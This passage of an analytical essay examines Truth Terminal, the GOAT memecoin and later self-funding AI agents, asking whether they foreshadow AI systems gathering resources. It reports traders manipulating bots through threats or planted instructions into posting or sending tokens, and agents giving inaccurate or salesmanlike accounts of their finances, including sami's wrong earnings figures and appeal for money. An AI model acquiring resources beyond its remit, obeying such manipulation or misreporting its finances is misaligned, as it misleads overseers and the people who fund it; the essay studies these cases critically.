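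Creating the token required even less from the model. Traders make coins out of anything that attracts attention. In the week when GOAT reached $278 million, a coin named after Moo Deng, a famous baby pygmy hippopotamus in a Thai zoo, had a market capitalisation of $90 million, according to DL News. GOAT was also not the first coin to attract buyers through a connection with AI. *This artist just made a memecoin that skyrocketed to a $77 million* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2023) describes Turbo, which an Australian artist known as Rhett Mankind created mostly with GPT-4. Mankind was openly in charge. These comparisons are rough, because demand for memecoins changes from month to month, but a coin could evidently reach tens of millions of dollars without a persuasive AI character behind it.

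GOAT went much higher than that, and people did a good deal of the promotion. DL News reports that the coin's value doubled by the end of the day that AISafetyMemes posted its viral thread, as readers misread the thread and told each other that a chatbot had created its own currency. Holders also had a reason to repeat the story. Blockworks quotes Ayrey as saying that the coin created "an extra incentive to spread a meme far and wide".

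Human celebrities can move such coins at least as much. In December 2024, Fortune carried a report that an obscure cryptocurrency had risen by more than 1,600% after Elon Musk changed his username on X to "Kekius Maximus". Russell had risen by 30% after Truth Terminal briefly endorsed it. Musk has a far larger audience, but the two cases suggest that fame moves these prices whether or not the famous account belongs to an AI.

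Traders sometimes manipulated the model. Pirate Wires reports that it once posted about a token after somebody threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually built a filter to reduce its contact with people in crypto. A human comedian who played along with such a threat as a joke would not have needed a filter. Promotional posts that traders manipulated the model into writing should not count as evidence of its influence over them.

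### The spelling mistake

On 20 October, Truth Terminal misspelled "groups" in a post about meditating monks, and the mistake sent GOAT's price down. This came close to testing what would have happened with a human author. The Defiant reports that GOAT fell by nearly 60%, to $0.21, and then recovered to $0.39. *GOAT Meme Coin Plummets 50% Amid Doubts Over AI-Driven ‘Terminal of Truths’* (Hoang, 2024) reports a fall from $0.40 to $0.20 and a recovery to $0.33 after Ayrey explained the mistake. He said the model's spelling got worse the longer it read Twitter, because it began to imitate what it had read.

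If buyers were paying partly for a machine author, that part of the price may have been larger than the fall in price, because few traders can have been certain that the author was human. Suppose, for illustration, that traders came to see a 60% chance that the author was human, and the price halved. If the price fell in proportion to that probability, certainty would have cut it by 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 83%.

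The fall in GOAT's price may have had other causes. GOAT had just reached a peak, memecoins often lose half their value in a day for no clear reason, and many people probably sold only because they expected others to sell. The recovery after Ayrey's explanation could mean that authorship mattered, but it could also have been ordinary bargain-hunting.

Still, the episode is consistent with Blockworks' suggestion that buyers could justify choosing this coin out of millions of memecoins because AI agents had supposedly spent months preparing it. A comedian who performed the same script under his own name would probably have ended up with a much less valuable coin.

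### The case for calling it performance art

Ayrey has often presented the project as partly a performance. The Defiant reports that when he disclosed his GOAT holdings in October, he promised not to sell until he had published a road map, a research paper and an "artist statement". In a podcast interview, he said he had decided to play a gullible AI researcher who talks to a language model and gets manipulated into doing its bidding. Pirate Wires describes him as "committed to the bit" of treating the model as a sovereign entity.

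Observers have described the affair in similar terms. Lazar calls it the most entertaining high-finance performance art since the band The KLF burned a million pounds. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* compares the account to an augmented reality game for crypto gamblers, in which players treat a fiction as part of the real world.

If this is right, the model's requests for freedom were part of a performance that Ayrey both directed and acted in. Andreessen took part too when he negotiated with the bot in public while knowing that the money would go to its operator. The interpretation also weakens one of the best pieces of evidence for the precursor reading, Ayrey's statement to Agnew that the model had persuaded him to act on its behalf. If Ayrey had decided to play someone gullible, he would have followed the model's requests even when they were not very persuasive.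 A few sentences after that statement, he also described selecting the branches, so he had chosen some of the text that persuaded him.

How much the audience knew is harder to establish. Ayrey's role was no secret. He confirmed in July that he had created the account's Bitcoin wallet, and he publicly called the bot "my little boy". But people who didn't look into the matter could easily miss his involvement. Horowitz and Andreessen introduced Truth Terminal to their podcast audience as an "autonomous chatbot" that produces its posts "independently", and the panic over a misspelled word suggests that many traders believed something similar. The Blockworks writer, who called the account "a somewhat human-guided stream of consciousness", doubted that the average buyer cared.

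Performance art therefore describes Ayrey and Andreessen better than it describes the buyers. A theatre audience knows it is watching an act, but some GOAT buyers seem to have thought the act was real, and others did not care as long as the price went up.

### Why a performance can still be evidence

Defenders of the precursor reading can accept nearly all of this. Even if Ayrey was performing, he still gave the model an account on X, a memory and an image generator, and Andreessen still sent the Bitcoin. If an AI ever sets out to gather resources through people, some of its helpers will probably also think they are taking part in a joke, an experiment or a work of art, and their help will be just as useful to it.

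The weakness in this reply is that people can pay real money for a performance. Passers-by who drop coins into the hat of an actor playing a beggar may be tipping the actor, so their coins don't necessarily show how they treat beggars. What we can learn from the gifts to Truth Terminal therefore depends on why people made them. The traders who airdropped tokens were mostly buying advertising, and Andreessen was paying for research and his own amusement. Neither motive would lead people to give much to an AI that was no longer famous or funny.

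The model may have affected Ayrey through more than the novelty of being a machine. He told Agnew that it had produced remarks so personal that he expected not to sleep for a week, and that he had a small existential crisis when he realised how easy it had been to build. He may have been exaggerating, but he had trained the model on his own conversations, so it was unusually well placed to write things that would unsettle him. An equally talented comedian without those conversations would have struggled to do the same.

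The novelty of an AI author should wear off as such accounts become common, and the money that depends on it should disappear, but text fitted closely to one person's history should become easier to produce. The human share of the work could also shrink. Ayrey read through the model's continuations himself, but an operator can have a second model score them and automatically publish the highest-scoring one. If Truth Terminal was funny because of his taste, accounts run this way should be duller. If they are just as popular, the human work mattered mostly because the models of 2024 could not yet do it.

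## How much money was there, and who controlled it?

The headlines about the first AI millionaire come from multiplying the number of GOAT tokens in Truth Terminal's wallet by their market price. On 20 October 2024 the wallet held about 1.93 million GOAT and the price touched $0.52, which, as Lazar points out, was just enough to value the holding at $1 million. Whether this amounted to money depends on how much the tokens could have sold for and who was able to sell them.

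### What market capitalisation measures

If someone creates a billion tokens and sells one to a friend for a dollar, the coin has a market capitalisation of $1 billion, which is the last traded price multiplied by the number of tokens. The creator is a billionaire on paper, but only one dollar has changed hands, and nobody has offered to buy the other 999,999,999 tokens.

GOAT had many real buyers, but its market capitalisation also exceeded the cash its holders could have taken out. New tokens on Solana usually trade against a pool, where a program manages a stock of the token and an established cryptocurrency. A seller puts tokens into the pool and takes currency out. In the most common design, the program sets the price so that the number of tokens multiplied by the amount of currency stays the same, apart from fees.

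Suppose a pool contains 40 million tokens and $1 million in currency. The price is then 2.5 cents, and if a billion tokens exist, the market capitalisation is $25 million. Someone then sells 40 million tokens, worth $1 million at that price. The pool now has twice as many tokens, so it must have half as much currency. The seller receives $500,000, and the price falls by three quarters. Unless new buyers arrive, sellers together cannot take out more than the $1 million in the pool.

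Something close to this happened in late October 2024, when thieves broke into Ayrey's X account and used it to promote their own token, which reached a market capitalisation of about $25 million. They sold 124.6 million tokens, worth about $3.1 million at the peak price, and received about $602,500, or roughly 19% of that value. Selling the same number into the imaginary pool above would have brought in about $757,000, so a thin market could explain most of the gap. The thieves probably also sold some tokens before or after the peak.

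Truth Terminal's GOAT would have sold for much closer to its paper value, because it was about 0.19% of all GOAT, while the thieves had sold more than 12% of their token. The 0.19% is based on a total of about a billion tokens. *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) Trading Down 9.1% Over Last Week* (Edgeman, 2026) confirms that total, since it gives a price of $0.0123 and a market capitalisation of $12.33 million.

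Truth Terminal's GOAT was easier to turn into cash than many sceptics assumed, because the coin was also heavily traded. On 27 November 2024, according to CoinGape's *GOAT Price At Risk?*, the price was about $0.84 and traders exchanged about $407 million of the coin in a day. At that price, Truth Terminal's 1.93 million GOAT was worth $1.6 million, or 0.4% of one day's trading. Some of this volume may have come from traders buying from themselves to make the coin look popular, but the market could probably still have absorbed the sale. Lazar had guessed in October that Truth Terminal could sell a good part of its GOAT without moving the price. He may have been too optimistic, because traders watched the wallet closely and might have rushed to sell once they saw it selling.

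### Why strangers sent tokens

The people who sent GOAT to Truth Terminal gave up much less than $1 million. CoinDesk (2024) reports that the coin's anonymous creator spent under $2 to issue it. According to Blockworks, GOAT then rose 16-fold in less than two weeks, to a market capitalisation of over $800 million. At the start of that rise, 1.93 million GOAT was worth roughly $100,000. Most of the later value came from other traders bidding up the price of tokens the account already had.

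By late October, Truth Terminal's wallet contained more than 300 different tokens, most of them with no real value. Blockworks compares the wallet to a billboard. Anyone can look up the wallet's contents, so a trader who sends a coin there shows its name to everyone who checks. This is "cheap advertising" even if the account never mentions the coin.

One gift was a coin called SCOOP. Fans searched the published conversations between the two copies of Claude and found a passage outlining a token, half of which was to go to someone called Tim. Somebody created the coin and sent half the supply to Truth Terminal. That half was worth over $7 million on paper that morning and $4.4 million later the same day.

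The gift of half of all SCOOP is weaker evidence for the precursor reading than it first appears. A few lines of machine-written text were enough to obtain it, but the tokens had cost almost nothing to make, and the publicity could raise the value of the half the giver kept. Truth Terminal also could not have sold half of all SCOOP for anything like $4.4 million. In the imaginary pool above, a seller with 500 million tokens would get only about $926,000.

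Vasileva reports in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* that by January 2025 the wallet held more than 500 kinds of token, together worth $43 million on paper. A single gift of 90,000 BORI tokens accounted for more than $25 million of this. Vasileva notes that selling such gifts would essentially have killed the projects behind them. The $43 million is therefore a much poorer guide to Truth Terminal's wealth than the $1 million figure was in October.

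### Who held the keys

Truth Terminal's model could not spend any of its tokens during the craze. Many people tried to trick it into sending them some by writing posts they hoped it would treat as instructions. Lazar calls these attempts pointless, because the account could act only through Ayrey. Blockworks wrote that the real test would come if the model could sign transactions and trade for itself.

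In a statement summarised by ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, Ayrey said that other people had given him GOAT tokens, that he had passed some on to friends and AI researchers, and that he still held 1.25 million, which The Defiant valued at $490,000. He said he had not traded since the excitement began because he knew too much about how the model worked for it to be fair. DL News reports that Andreessen said he owned no GOAT and had no involvement with the coin beyond his grant to the account.

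In the wallets Ayrey disclosed, he and Truth Terminal together held about 3.2 million GOAT, or 0.3% of the supply, which is far too little to support a theory that he secretly kept most of the coin. Even after giving some away, Ayrey held about 65% as much GOAT as Truth Terminal did. Some of the people who sent him GOAT may simply have wanted to thank him. Others may have understood that he helped decide what the account published, and hoped a gift to him would get its attention.

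On 27 November Ayrey announced that he was moving Truth Terminal's tokens to a multi-signature wallet, which has several private keys and makes a payment only when enough keyholders approve it. A common arrangement requires three signatures out of five, so a single key is not enough to take the funds. Ayrey promised that nobody would buy or sell anything from the wallet until he had published rules for managing it.

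In January 2025 he said a new foundation would hold all of Truth Terminal's wallets and intellectual property. CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* (2025) reports that he had also gathered a council of "highly ethical humans" to act as the model's agents and advocates and supply it with training data. He planned to donate his own GOAT to Truth Terminal when practical.

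Ayrey described the foundation as a temporary guardianship. According to a translation published by Coinlive, the eventual aim was to make Truth Terminal "a sovereign, independent entity" that answered to nobody's expectations but its own. In an ordinary guardianship, a court can hold the guardian accountable for how they handle the ward's property. A language model is not a legal person, so it cannot own the property or complain to a court about its guardian. The people who run the foundation may follow the model's output faithfully, but the model has no legal way to make them do so.

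The foundation also had a tax purpose. Vasileva writes that lawyers looked for a way to assign the tokens to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey with a huge tax bill on their paper value. An operator who could owe tax on millions of dollars' worth of gifts he was unable to sell would have good reason to set up a separate legal body, even if he had no interest in making an AI independent.

### What the foundation did with the tokens

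On 21 January 2025 Ayrey and the project's financial committee raised spendable funds by selling Fartcoin from the collection. The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* (2024) lists Fartcoin and GOAT among the coins that the account had promoted. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*, the sellers accepted a private offer from an anonymous buyer, who had to agree not to resell the tokens in a way that would disturb the market.

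According to Vasileva, 15 million Fartcoin left the wallet. At the $1.45 price she quotes from two days later, they would have been worth nearly $22 million. Vasileva, CoinGape and ChainCatcher don't report what the buyer paid, but buyers who accept limits on resale usually expect a discount, so the foundation may have received much less. Still, Ayrey said it could now afford to hire staff, give grants and buy GPUs, the chips that run AI models.

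This sale is better evidence for the precursor reading than the paper million. In July 2024 Truth Terminal posted requests for a better processor, and six months later a foundation set up in its name had the money to buy one. That money came from selling gifts the account had attracted. The evidence is weaker on control, because Ayrey and the committee chose what to sell, accepted the terms and decided how to use the proceeds.

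They spent part of the proceeds on more GOAT. Around the same time, CoinGape reports, a large trader exchanged 902,374 Fartcoin, worth $1.2 million, for 3.07 million GOAT. Vasileva says many people thought the trader was connected to Truth Terminal, and that Truth Terminal held 0.5% of the GOAT supply after the deal. The amounts are consistent with a connection, because adding 3.07 million to the original 1.93 million gives 5 million GOAT, which is 0.5% of the supply.

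If the foundation did make this purchase, it was a bad investment. Walen (2026), in *Goatseus Maximus 1-Day Volume Reaches $3.04 Million (GOAT)*, puts the coin's market capitalisation at $19.49 million on 25 September 2026, about 98.5% below its peak of $1.3 billion. The 3.07 million GOAT would then have been worth about $60,000, a loss of 95%. The value of the original gift changed as follows:

| Date | Price of GOAT | Value of 1.93 million GOAT | Source of the price |
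|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2024 | $0.52 | $1,004,000 | Lazar |
| 21 October 2024 | $0.21 | $405,000 | The Defiant |
| 27 November 2024 | $0.84 | $1,618,000 | CoinGape |
| 23 January 2025 | $0.32 | $609,000 | CoinGape |
| 25 June 2026 | $0.0123 | $24,000 | Edgeman |
| 25 September 2026 | $0.0195 | $38,000 | Calculated from Walen |

Andreessen's grant would have kept its value much better if Ayrey had left it all in Bitcoin. Edgeman also quotes GOAT's price in Bitcoin, which implies that one Bitcoin cost about $61,500 in June 2026. At that price, the grant would have been worth about $53,000, more than twice as much as the gift of GOAT that made Truth Terminal a millionaire.

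Outsiders know little about what the foundation has done since the sale. Most of what reporters wrote about its activities came from Ayrey's own posts. Anyone can follow tokens between blockchain addresses, but the record does not show who decided to move them, whether the model influenced the decision, or what the foundation bought after converting its tokens to ordinary money.

### What were the buyers paying for?

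People could have bought GOAT because the model did something well, because they believed an AI was acting on its own, or because many people were talking about the coin. These motives overlap, but several events tested them in different ways.

The spelling mistake of 20 October is the best evidence that buyers cared who was writing the account's posts. The model stayed the same, and only traders' beliefs about it changed. The mistake also brought the account more attention, since The Defiant found dozens of posts on X expressing suspicion about it. If buyers had cared only about attention, the price should have risen, but it fell. Even if the fall had other causes, these posts are hard to explain unless some holders cared who was writing.

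The Defiant says that traders cut GOAT's market capitalisation by more than $150 million, but the prices it gives imply a drop of about $310 million from peak to trough. Both figures are larger than the amount of cash that sellers collected.

A post from Ayrey's account was enough to push the thieves' token to $25 million without any endorsement from Truth Terminal. However, Ayrey was famous because of his AI, and many buyers probably took the token for an official product of the same project. The theft therefore shows that people could make money from the AI's fame without its help, but it doesn't show what they could have made if the AI had never existed. GOAT's peak was about 50 times higher. Truth Terminal's endorsement may explain some of that difference, but GOAT also had weeks to attract buyers, while the thieves were trying to cash out.

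The price of a coin called Russell jumped after Truth Terminal posted about a dog with the same name. Arkham's *Did Someone Bot an AI Bot?* (2024) describes the post, which addressed the dog's owner, Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, about its breed. A remark about a dog's breed gives nobody a reason to think that a coin is worth more, so traders presumably bought because they expected other traders to notice the post and buy too.

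Arkham also found that one trader bought $7,500 worth of Russell two minutes before the post and sold it over the next two hours for a profit of $20,000. The average selling price was therefore almost 3.7 times the purchase price, so the coin must have briefly risen by far more than the 30% that other observers recorded.

The timing led some people to suspect that the trader knew what the account was about to post. But the same trader had bought $2,500 worth of Russell a week earlier and sold it at a small loss, so this may have been a second gamble that paid off. Either way, the profit came from people who bought later at higher prices, and none of it went to Truth Terminal, although its post had prompted their purchases.

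In January 2025 traders reacted to a decision that Ayrey and the committee had made and publicly explained. CoinGape reports that GOAT rose by 16% in a day and Fartcoin fell by 16% after Ayrey said that Truth Terminal had exchanged some Fartcoin for GOAT. The purchase may have pushed GOAT up a little, but most of the reaction probably came from traders who wanted to own whatever the famous wallet held. They did not seem to mind that people were now choosing its investments.

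Attention is the simplest explanation for most of these price movements, though belief in an independent AI seems to have contributed to GOAT's. Nothing here suggests that buyers were paying for the model's abilities. If they had been, a better model should have made a more valuable coin. The operator could profit just as well by exaggerating an ordinary model's independence if buyers were paying for their belief in it.

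## What have later persona accounts and self-funding agents done?

Truth Terminal was the first of a kind, at least in that people copied it. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes ElizaOS, a free kit for making agents with their own wallets and X accounts, which programmers built after Truth Terminal's success. People have since used it to launch thousands of agents. This doesn't settle whether Truth Terminal's income was a fluke. If Truth Terminal was a precursor, later accounts should need less human help and draw money from a wider group of people.

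### Agents that lived off coin buyers

The account aixbt, which started in late 2024, posts commentary on crypto markets. People who hold its token can use a terminal that analyses prices and market mood, whereas buyers of GOAT got no service. A person who goes by 0rxbt oversees the account.

In March 2025 aixbt lost about 55 ether, then worth roughly $100,000. According to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), 0rxbt said an intruder had got into the dashboard used to run the bot. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* quotes a post in which the account instead wrote that it "got baited" into sending the money, and notes that the account put the loss at only 30 ether. 0rxbt denied that anyone had tricked the agent and said the intruder had used the dashboard to queue two replies that triggered the payment. The account then stopped mentioning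 bait and promised better security.

0rxbt had a reason to prefer the break-in story, because customers can forgive poor dashboard security more easily than an agent that strangers can persuade to give away $100,000. But the team paused the dashboard and moved the keys afterwards, so people evidently had access to both. Either way, the persona's posts about its finances were unreliable. The token fell by more than 21% that day.

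Spore.fun was an attempt to remove the operator altogether. Marvin Tong and a team at Phala Network, a company that rents out secure computing, launched it on 25 December 2024 and called it a "Hunger Games for AI agents". Each agent issued a memecoin and had to pay for its computing out of the proceeds. If the coin reached a valuation of $500,000, the agent could have successors. If it did not reach that valuation within a set time, such as 14 days, the program shut the agent down. People could buy the coins, talk to the agents on X and vote on changes to their design, but the rules barred them from running an agent directly.

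The original agent had 13 successors over four generations. Hu and Rong report that only the original was still running by 18 May 2025. It had $114,072 in its wallet, and its coin had a market capitalisation of $1.1 million. It posted 17,214 times between January and April, and 16,268 of those posts were replies to other accounts.

Spore.fun's surviving agent is better evidence of control than Truth Terminal, since the agent's own program paid its bills. But the developers twice intervened to rewrite the launch procedure, because traders and bots were buying up each new coin the instant it appeared and leaving ordinary buyers with nothing. One developer recalled that the market was "so hot" that the first two successors' coins drew large sums almost immediately, which left those agents little time to persuade anyone first.

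Hu and Rong present Truth Terminal as the model for such experiments, but they wrongly say it issued GOAT itself, which makes Truth Terminal look more independent than it was.

### Lobstar Wilde and its own keys

Unlike Truth Terminal, Lobstar Wilde could sign its own transactions, and within three days it had given away all of its own coin by mistake.

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, set up the agent on 20 February 2026. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that he gave it a wallet with $50,000 in Solana's currency, SOL, and an X account on which to document its progress towards $1 million. He built it with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging apps and other tools. Pash thought developers should give agents desires and a personality instead of lists of prohibitions.

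The events of 2024 then repeated themselves with Lobstar Wilde, in at most two days instead of the three months they had taken with Truth Terminal. An AI insider had put in about $50,000, and strangers created a coin named after the bot, LOBSTAR, and gave the bot 5% of the supply. Trading in the coin also generated fees that went straight into the bot's wallet.

Lobstar Wilde had been sending small amounts of LOBSTAR tokens to people who asked for help, usually adding an insult. One user claimed that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment. The bot tried to send him a little over $300 worth of tokens but sent all it held, about 53 million. The post quoted by ForkLog (2026) gives the intended gift as "four dollars", so the persona had confused SOL with dollars.

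Reports differed on the value of the tokens it had given away. SolanaFloor put it at $441,000, while *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) put it at roughly $250,000. The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes for around $40,000, which is 9% of the higher figure and 16% of the lower one.

According to a technical explanation Pash later published, the program had crashed before it could save its recent memory. After he restarted it, the model still had its notes about its character and could infer its habit of buying a few tokens and passing them on, but it had lost the record that it already owned 52 million. When it next bought some tokens and checked its balance, it treated the whole balance as the new purchase and sent it all.

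Some traders suspected a publicity stunt. Pash's explanation is detailed and plausible, but the mistake did work as publicity. Within 24 hours LOBSTAR had a market capitalisation of about $13 million, and by the end of the weekend the bot's wallet reportedly held more than $300,000 again. A competent trading program would not have given away its holdings. The bot recovered through trading fees and renewed interest in the coin, because people found the blunder funny.

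Unlike Truth Terminal, Lobstar Wilde also paid people to do things. It asked followers to write poems or visit public landmarks and sent about $500 worth of tokens to those who showed they had done it. Paying people will often be an easier way for an AI to get something done in the physical world than persuading them to do it for free. In this case, the tasks were jokes and the money came from people trading a memecoin.

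LOBSTAR's $13 million was 1% of GOAT's peak, even though Pash had far better models to choose from than Ayrey did in 2024. This is only weak evidence against the idea that better models will attract larger sums, because GOAT's collapse suggests that demand for AI memecoins had shrunk in the meantime. Lobstar Wilde needed less help from its operator than Truth Terminal did, but its money came from the same kind of people.

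### From gifts to earnings

An agent funded by coin trading fees runs out of money when traders lose interest. In 2026 some developers tried to build agents that would earn money through work instead. The best known is Automaton, part of developer Sigil Wen's Conway project. It gives a language model a crypto wallet, which the model can use to pay for servers and for its own use of AI models. Wen's project description defines an automaton as an agent that needs no human operator, and says that it stops existing if it cannot pay.

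In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen said that thousands of automatons were running and regularly checking for new versions of their software. He also said that he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, that the agents were using them up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his personal credit cards trying to keep up.

None of these claims is about income. Checks for new versions show that many copies are running. The used-up credits were an expense, and the credit cards show who paid it. By his own account, Wen was funding agents that were supposed to fund themselves. He said that most attempts fail but was vague about which agents earned anything, explaining that an agent with a profitable strategy would keep it secret, as a human trader would. That is a good reason not to disclose the strategies, but he could have published the agents'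 total earnings without doing so.

Fortune Cat, an agent running on Conway's servers, reports in *Surviving as an AI Agent* that its balance was about $7.61 after more than 230 hours. Without knowing its starting balance, readers can't tell whether it made or lost money.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) provides much better figures. The researchers, most of them at the Japanese company Alternative Machine and the University of Tokyo, ran six agents on the open internet for about 12 weeks from late March 2026. The agents used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and one used a smaller model that ran locally. Each agent started with $600, and every call to a model reduced its balance. An agent that ran out of money would count as dead.

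None of the six agents earned enough to keep going. From 9 May the researchers instead paid each of them a basic income of $15 a day. Shortly before day 80, an agent called sami put a short book of its essays on sale, and on day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5, a third of sami's daily income. Masumori and colleagues count this as the first money any of the agents had earned outside tasks the researchers had set.

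The researchers give two reasons for the failure. The agents' software was not yet good enough at sustained, unassigned work, and the internet gave them few ways to earn, since most websites are built for humans who can verify a phone number and pass a test designed to keep bots out. Masumori and colleagues add that a model that is competent at solving the problems it is given is much weaker at finding problems whose solution would help it survive. This makes it harder to apply Omohundro's argument to present systems, because the six agents had an obvious use for money but were still bad at getting it.

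The agent sami has also published its own accounts. *I'm an AI Agent With a $600 Budget* (sami openlife, 2026) reports that in its first days the agent made four contributions to software projects that offered rewards totalling $375. The page offering the rewards then disappeared, and after four days the agent had no revenue. A later essay, *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* (samiopenlife), describes two publishing sites that banned or suspended the agent, a marketplace for agents that rejected all its bids, and another where it found no work.

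The headline figures of $2,370 and $50 are anecdotal and probably wrong. $2,370 is exactly 79 days at $30 a day, so the model seems to have multiplied a daily budget by a number of days. Under the budget the researchers describe, sami could have spent about $1,155 by then (the original $600 plus $15 a day for 37 days). The essay attributes the $50 to a single programming job in the second week, which fits the researchers' account only if they had arranged the job or had some other reason not to count it. The essay also advertises a booklet as the product of "a year" of self-examination, although the agent was less than three months old.

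It ends with an appeal for money. The agent wrote that it would stop if nothing changed, and that buying the $5 booklet was the most direct way to help. By then the researchers had been paying its allowance for about five weeks. Truth Terminal's posts about wanting to be free also mixed need with salesmanship, and they brought in $50,000 from one reader. The researchers report only one sale for sami, of the $5 booklet.

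### Four levels of independence

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, offer a scale on which to compare these cases. A self-sovereign agent, as they define it, can keep itself running by obtaining and spending resources without continuing human involvement. They divide the way there into four levels:

- **Level 1:** the agent can use tools and carry out long tasks, but a sponsor provides its accounts, computing and money.
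- **Level 2:** the agent controls its own funds and brings in enough to cover its costs, though it still depends on a particular server or account.
- **Level 3:** the agent no longer depends on any single server or provider.
- **Level 4:** the agent can also revise its own methods and code as conditions change.

An agent passes from level 1 to level 2 when it breaks even:

expected revenue ≥ model use + other tools + server rental + transaction fees + failed attempts

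Both sides cover the same period, such as a week. The last term can be large for an agent that fails often, because the agent pays for its failures as well as its successes. Revenue here is an expected value, so one lucky sale doesn't put an agent on level 2 unless similar sales are likely to follow.

The levels below are inferred from the evidence on each case:

| Case | Who supplied the money | Who could spend it | Did income cover costs? | Level |
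|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | Andreessen, then coin traders | Ayrey, later a foundation | Yes, through gifts | 1 |
| aixbt | Probably token buyers | The bot, and people with access to its keys | Unknown | 1 |
| Spore.fun's original agent | Coin traders | The agent, by design | Apparently, up to May 2025 | 2 |
| Lobstar Wilde | Pash, then coin traders | The agent | Yes, in its first days | 2 at most |
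| Automaton agents | Wen and other users | The agents, by design | Unknown | 1, unless some earn in secret |
| OpenLife agents | The researchers | The agents, within a set budget | No | 1 |

People controlled Truth Terminal's wallet, although Qu and colleagues describe the agent as managing it and treat the agent as partly self-sovereign. An agent that can't spend its money belongs on level 1, however much it holds.

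The scale measures independence regardless of where the money comes from, so coin fees, gifts and wages all count as revenue. If Lobstar Wilde could have turned a tenth of its $300,000 into cash, it could have paid an OpenLife agent's allowance for more than five years. The two cases closest to level 2 got that far because traders were excited about a coin, while the agents that tried to sell their work stayed at level 1. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that most such agents are fragile because they have a single source of income, usually a memecoin.

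In a draft dated 16 March 2026, Qu and colleagues read the existing benchmarks as showing that agents could earn enough by working to cover their costs on a range of tasks. In the 13 April version, they found only "limited evidence" that agents can support themselves over long periods, and cited a success rate of 2.5% on freelance projects. That rate has since risen a great deal.

### Can an agent now earn its keep?

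The 2.5% comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test built from 240 real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents the client's original instructions and files. Human judges then compared the results with the paid professional's work. The main score is the share of projects on which they judged that a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. Half of the projects had taken the professional more than 11.5 hours. The average price across all the projects was $632.60, and the median was $200.

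In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for the model Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, and 21.3% for the next best model in its table, Claude Opus 5.5.

A rough version of the break-even condition shows what this means for an agent's finances. Suppose a client pays the full price for acceptable work and nothing otherwise. The expected pay for a project is then the success rate multiplied by the price:

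| Model | Success rate | Expected pay, average project | Expected pay, median project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent of October 2025 | 2.5% | $16 | $5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $32 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $261 | $83 |

The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. If Fable 5 had spent the full amount every time, it would have lost an average of about $50 per project. Fable 5.2 would make about $111 per project at the same cost. To break even at that cost, a model must succeed on about 24% of projects ($150 ÷ $632.60). The best models passed that rate between the summer and November of 2026.

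The profit depends on getting some large jobs, since an agent that did only $200 projects would still lose money at $150 each. The calculation also assumes that the model succeeds as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. This assumption has some support, because the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were no lower on projects that took professionals longer.

So it is no longer reasonable to argue that agents' work is too poor to support them. The OpenLife agents' failure is also weaker evidence than it was in June, because they ran on models from a generation that did badly on this test. Claude Opus 4.6, a larger relative of the model behind sami, scored only 4.17%.

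However, the test's agents don't have to find a client, win a bid or keep an account open, which was the hardest part of sami's working life. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that required dealing with people. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that tasks in this and similar tests are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could do a whole job. A freelancer who let down 59% of clients would soon have terrible reviews. The test's prices are also what people charged when competing with other people. If thousands of agents bid for the same projects, prices should fall towards the cost of running an agent.

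The money from an AI model's work also goes to whoever bills for it, so a company that uses Fable 5.2 to design floor plans keeps the fee and the model acquires nothing. Earnings would support the precursor reading only if the agent kept the money and decided how to use it, as the designers of Automaton and OpenLife intended. If such agents succeed by selling floor plans, they would confirm the worry about AI systems acquiring resources. But they would have little need for a persona or patrons, so their success would have little to do with Truth Terminal.

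### The launches nobody heard about

Reporters write about agents that get rich or make spectacular mistakes. Most agents do neither, so the famous cases are a poor guide to how an ordinary one fares. This selection bias matters a great deal when agents are cheap to launch. Suppose people launch 5,000 persona accounts and each has a one in 1,000 chance of getting a windfall by luck. About five will get one, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%. Someone who hears only about those five will look for what was special about them, even though they were just lucky.

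Makers' own reports have the same problem. Qu and colleagues mention a LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The claim may well be true, but people whose agents earned nothing had less reason to post about them.

The remedy is to follow a whole group from the start and count the failures. Spore.fun comes close. One of its 14 agents was still running after five months, and its $114,072 comes to about $8,100 per agent launched. OpenLife is a better example because the researchers reported on all six of their agents. None supported itself. But six is a small sample, and if each agent had a 40% chance of success, all six would still fail about 5% of the time. The six also shared most of their software, so they provide less evidence than six unrelated agents would.

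Selection bias doesn't refute the precursor reading. Even though most launches fail, successful traits could still spread through imitation if success depends on something that can be copied. Spore.fun comes closest to testing this, because each successor started with a slightly altered version of its parent's settings. Some successors must have reached the $500,000 mark, since they had successors of their own, but all 13 were gone within five months. Either they didn't inherit enough of what kept the original agent going, or the market had cooled by the time they needed it.

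## How can an outsider tell whether the AI or a person is acting?

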